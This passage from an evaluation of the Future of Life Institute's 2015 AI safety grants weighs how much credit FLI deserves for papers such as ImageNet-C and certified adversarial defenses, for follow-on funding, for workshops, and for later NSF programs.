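Acknowledgements name some of those other funders. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), Liang's group followed up on its certificate against altered images. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022) came from a student of Dietterich and Alan Fern, seven years after the FLI projects began. The table lists the support acknowledged in these and three earlier papers.

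| Paper | Subject | Funders thanked |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Corrupted images | FLI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Outlier exposure | FLI, NVIDIA (donated processors) |
| Koh and Liang | Influence functions | FLI, Microsoft |
| *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* | Certificates against altered images | FLI, Open Philanthropy, Hertz Foundation, NSF |
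| *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* | Detecting new classes | FLI, NSF, DARPA (three programs) |

If every funder reported every paper that acknowledged its support, these five papers would be counted twelve times. If the funders of each paper split the credit equally, FLI would get credit for about 2.6 of the five. But an equal split is also arbitrary, because it would count a few donated processors the same as several years of a student's salary. Researchers rarely say how much each funder gave or what the money bought.

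The semidefinite paper is unusually informative about who paid for what. FLI and Open Philanthropy partially supported the work as a whole, while the Hertz Foundation and the NSF supported one of its authors, Jacob Steinhardt, through personal fellowships. Those fellowships probably provided most of the money for his training, although his name on so many papers from Liang's FLI project might suggest that FLI did.

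### One paper traced to its funder

ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images, is a good example to trace because it became a standard test and Hendrycks and Dietterich thanked only one funder, FLI. At first sight, FLI can claim full credit for funding it.

The dates complicate this. Hendrycks and Dietterich posted a first version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, in July 2018. It already contained ImageNet-C and a collection of icons that they later replaced with ImageNet-P. They posted the final version in March 2019. If Dietterich's grant funded the work, as seems likely, the first version appeared in the second-to-last month of the longest period FLI had planned to support, and the final version about half a year after that period ended. Neither version gives the work's start date.

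Dietterich originally planned to work on anomaly detection and explanation, not the benchmark. Hendrycks had been working on reliability before he joined the FLI-funded research, and his paper with Dietterich cites a 2017 paper he wrote with Kevin Gimpel on detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. It also cites other groups that were doing similar work. By 2017 Dodge and Karam had compared people with neural networks on distorted images, and Temel and colleagues had built a data set of traffic signs in difficult conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich still believed theirs were the first comprehensive benchmarks of this kind.

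The research was probably also cheap. It used existing photographs and largely relied on networks that others had designed and trained. Dietterich's entire grant was $200,000, and it also helped pay for the work on alarm thresholds and the rebuilt anomaly benchmark, so this paper can have used only part of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't say what the money paid for.

One way to estimate FLI's share of the benchmark's value is to estimate how likely the benchmark was to exist without the grant. If the chance was 70 percent, FLI can claim 30 percent, plus more if the grant made the benchmark appear sooner. The 70 percent is a guess, but a figure much below 50 percent is hard to defend for an inexpensive project on a subject the student already worked on. FLI's share is therefore probably less than half, even though nobody else appears in the acknowledgements.

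Still, if FLI had held Dietterich strictly to his proposal, it might not have gotten the most widely used result of his grant.

### Follow-on money

A later grant shows that someone was willing to pay for more, which an acknowledgement does not. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) describes the best example among the ten. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years, starting in July 2017, for Liang and about three graduate students. That is five times what FLI had recommended for Liang's project, and about four times as much per year.

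Liang planned to spend around 20 percent of his research time on the new agenda. Three of its four topics were close to the work FLI had funded: resisting adversarial attacks, checking that machine learning software is implemented correctly, and "knowing what you don't know". The fourth was using language to tell systems what their goals are.

Dewey investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. He had worked on FLI's competition, so he had a good chance to see how Liang's first project was going. It's plausible, then, that the FLI grant led to the larger one, although Open Philanthropy didn't mention FLI among its reasons, which were to train younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a field.

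It also avoided some of the problems of FLI's competition. Two months before the award, it gave Liang $25,000 so that he could spend substantial time on his application, whereas FLI's finalists wrote 15-page proposals at their own expense. It disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising, but chose to keep the agenda open and discuss the disagreements as the research went on. Dewey had previously doubted one line of research until Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful.

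Follow-on funding can be a misleading sign of a grant's effect because successful researchers attract money whether or not a particular grant helped them. Ziebart's later NSF award is weaker evidence than Liang's follow-on grant because the NSF had funded Ziebart's research before FLI did. A large follow-on grant also makes it harder to attribute later results to the original grant. After July 2017, Liang's group had two funders interested in AI safety, and the newer one was giving much more.

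### Students and colleagues

The people a grant supports can have a longer influence than its papers. Anqi Liu and Daniel Selsam both wrote doctoral theses with some FLI support, and Hendrycks went on to co-found the Center for AI Safety. But the success of former students may only show that FLI picked good laboratories, and some of them would have worked on the same problems anyway.

A better test would follow every student and postdoc on the ten projects for five or ten years and compare them with others from the same laboratories who had no FLI money. Nobody seems to have done this. It would take little work, since most researchers' careers are easy to follow online, but with perhaps twenty or thirty people it could detect only large differences.

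FLI's money also helped researchers meet. The clearest case is "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop on 23 June 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York. Open Philanthropy says the FLI grant supported the workshop and thought it had helped build the field, although Steinhardt, the lead organizer, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

Steinhardt organized the workshop with Dietterich, Liang, two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. Steinhardt's call for papers (2016) had three themes:

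- robustness to new or hostile inputs
- adaptation when the environment changes
- monitoring, so that people can judge whether a system still works and step in if it doesn't

The organizers wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run". They also asked how a system should act in "radically new contexts", a phrase from the research priorities that accompanied FLI's call for proposals.

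According to Kumar, the discussions ranged from estimating causes in medical data to proving that a learned policy obeys rules about the order of events. Participants also recommended "red teams" that corrupt a system's data to test it. Liang thought a research community was "coalescing nicely", though this is the view of one of the organizers.

The workshop's later history is better evidence. It returned that December at NIPS, another leading conference, with 29 papers and co-sponsorship from CSER, a center at Cambridge that studies existential risks. The third edition, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* at ICML in 2017, was again about robustness, adaptation and noticing when something has changed. Koh and Liang's FLI-funded research also drew on the first edition. They discuss a paper from it by Cadamuro and colleagues, who looked for a small set of training labels to change to correct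 a wrong prediction. Koh and Liang applied influence functions to a closely related problem in a wider range of models.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Two days before the workshop, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which became much better known than anything the ten projects produced. The paper described five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning, including distribution shift. For that problem it proposed, for example, training a speech recognition system on standard recordings and then checking whether its confidence estimates reflect its lower accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

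Several of the authors had links to FLI. Amodei had served on the review panel, Paul Christiano had his own FLI grant, which the acknowledgements cite by number, and Steinhardt belonged to Liang's group. The section on distribution shift also discusses estimating a model's errors without labels, which Steinhardt and Liang covered in an FLI-funded paper later that year.

That doesn't show that the paper came out of FLI's competition. The acknowledgements list FLI funding only for Christiano, who did a minority of his work as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, encouraged the authors to publish. Two of them had already written informal posts about AI safety that inspired parts of the paper. The competition may have selected people who were already turning to this kind of work.

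The grant program could still have helped by giving Amodei a reason to read dozens of proposals on AI safety a year before the paper. Open Philanthropy thought its own involvement in the competition might have increased his engagement with the subject, but was not confident. FLI can fairly claim that it supported one author and brought several into contact with the subject, but it would need much more evidence to claim that it caused the paper.

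The influence of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is easier to establish. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the original paper's list of problems "commonly cited" and compares three of them with failures in real systems, looking for aspects that the original definitions leave out. This scrutiny suggests that people use the paper. But Amodei and colleagues may have drawn attention away from some of FLI's other projects. They praised the formal proofs about aircraft collision avoidance, to which Platzer's group had contributed, but noted that such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

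### The NSF and DARPA

Government agencies have much larger budgets than FLI, so even a small change in what they fund could matter more than the grants. The best-documented change came on 28 August 2015, when the NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited proposals on intelligent systems that "recognize their own limits, accurately predict their own breakdown, and act appropriately". The topics included measuring uncertainty, self-diagnosis and making sure that a system behaves properly once it is in use. Liang and Dietterich had asked FLI to fund similar research.

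As Open Philanthropy understood it, NSF program director Hector Munoz-Avila, one of the two contacts named in the NSF letter, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued for wording similar to that of FLI's call. Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the grant competition was also a reason he contacted Russell.

FLI's first projects were due to start on 1 September, four days after the NSF letter, so their results can't have influenced it. If FLI had an effect, it came through the Puerto Rico conference, the open letter, the call for proposals or Russell himself. A funder could have had the same effect without awarding any grants, although the prospect of $6 million may have made people pay more attention to the open letter.

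The effect on funding is also unclear. The NSF stressed that the letter did not create a new program or a special competition. Proposals had to compete with all the others for the existing budget, so the letter could shift money toward reliability but did not add any.

The link to DARPA is much weaker. DARPA's explainable AI program addressed a problem that Liang's and Dietterich's groups also worked on. Open Philanthropy thought the program might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but had no specific evidence of a connection. The review did conclude that academics such as Russell may have more influence on NSF and DARPA calls for proposals than Open Philanthropy had expected.

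Similar wording is a poor substitute for that kind of evidence. The NSF also sought machines that are "aware of their capabilities and limitations" through its Smart and Autonomous Systems program. This sounds like the 2015 letter, but no public record seems to connect the program to FLI. Many researchers worried about the same failures and would naturally have described them in the same terms.

### A $20 million program in 2023

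The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program (2023) had its own budget of $20 million over two years. The NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for it, a quarter of the total.

Much of the call could describe FLI's reliability projects. It covers the risk of "silent failures", such as unjustified confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and the need for resilience to "unknown unknowns", the phrase Dietterich had used for his project. But that phrase was common long before 2015, so it is weak evidence of where the program came from.

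The NSF was stricter than FLI about what counted as safety research. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy, while FLI had given no rule for such projects. Every proposal to the NSF had to define safety in plain English, list the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe, and explain how the team would test that the system was safe. The NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which would have ruled out Rubinstein's project and parts of Li's and Liang's.

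The first 11 projects received $10.9 million, according to the NSF, or about $1 million each. FLI's ten reliability projects averaged about $159,000. A team at Wisconsin would work on detecting unfamiliar data, one at Princeton on a supervisor that intervenes when a robot is about to act unsafely, and one at Pennsylvania on combining conformal prediction with reinforcement learning. None of the 11 was based at a university that had hosted one of FLI's ten.

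That could mean the subject had spread far beyond FLI's grantees, or that it had developed elsewhere with little influence from them. The strongest connection is Open Philanthropy, which funded both programs. Its experience in 2015 may have made it more interested in working with the NSF, but this is speculation. Eight years of rapid progress in AI had given the NSF plenty of other reasons to act.

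### What FLI changed in 2018

FLI's next grant call, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), offers some evidence of how it saw the first round. FLI limited funding to research on artificial general intelligence. It explained that the field had grown considerably since 2015, with new research groups and potential funders, but that many of them worked on immediate or fairly short-term problems. It added that few resources were going to the problems that would become crucial if AI learned to outperform people at everything.

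| | 2015 call | 2018 call |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term work qualified if it was | a likely first step toward solving long-term problems | a "necessary stepping stone" toward safe general AI |
| Typical project grant | $100,000–$500,000 | $50,000–$400,000 |
| Expected share for computer science | about 50% | about 70% |

The new rule required applicants to explain clearly why their work was a necessary step. This would have been a serious obstacle for most of the ten, because the eight who worked on near-term problems had not done so in their public proposals. Kumar and Steunebrink, who wrote about self-improving machines, would have had the least trouble.

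FLI didn't criticize the reliability projects when it made this change. Its stated reason was that other funders had moved into near-term safety, and a small funder should then go where money is scarce. That would have made sense even if every 2015 project had succeeded. But the stricter wording does suggest that FLI no longer wanted to assume such work had long-term value.

FLI kept much of the rest, including its 15 percent cap on overhead and its warning against "fishing for money", by which it meant repackaging an existing research program to fit the call. It also still decided each year whether to renew multi-year grants, even though one-year payments had caused trouble for grantees.

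### What would have happened anyway

The strongest evidence would come from comparing what happened with what would have happened without the grants. Nobody can observe the latter, but rival research sometimes gives a good idea of it.

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang present a way to guarantee a limit on a network's error rate when images are altered. They describe work by Kolter and Wong, which appeared shortly after an early version of their paper, as "parallel and independent". When the two teams compared networks of the same design, Kolter and Wong's method guaranteed an error rate of at most 26 percent, against 35 percent for Liang's group. Networks with such guarantees would therefore have arrived at almost the same time without Liang's group.

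The Stanford method might not have appeared without the grant. It wasn't interchangeable with the competing method, since each gave useless limits for the network trained with the other. Later in 2018, the semidefinite paper lowered the limit for the Stanford network from 35 to 20 percent without retraining it. Tjeng and Tedrake, who were working on the same problem, reached 30 percent for that network. FLI's money may therefore have contributed a tighter guarantee for some networks, which is a real achievement but a much smaller one than the first certified defense would be.

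By contrast, hardly anyone outside Platzer's group was likely to write its tactics for KeYmaera X. But the group also had money from the NSF and the Air Force, and could have used it to write them later or more slowly. The lack of rivals shows that the researchers were hard to replace, but it doesn't show that the tactics depended on the grant.

Open Philanthropy made the only broad attempt to judge whether the grants had a lasting effect. It thought nine of the 37 projects were unlikely to have happened without the competition, though it didn't say that all the others would have gone ahead. More than ten years after the awards, nobody seems to have published a fuller assessment.

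FLI could still produce a comparison group if it kept the panel's ranking. The extra money funded about eight proposals that would otherwise have been rejected, and the ones ranked just below them were probably almost as good but received nothing. An evaluator could compare what the two groups of researchers did over the following years, ideally without knowing who had won. If the winners did much more work on reliability, the grants would be the most likely reason.

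A comparison this small would detect only a large effect. Suppose six of the eight winners and three of eight near misses were still working on AI safety five years later. If the grants had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the winners' favor about 16 percent of the time. To get a clearer answer, funders would have to plan for it from the start by keeping their rankings, asking rejected applicants for permission to follow their work, and perhaps drawing lots among proposals the panel rates about equally.
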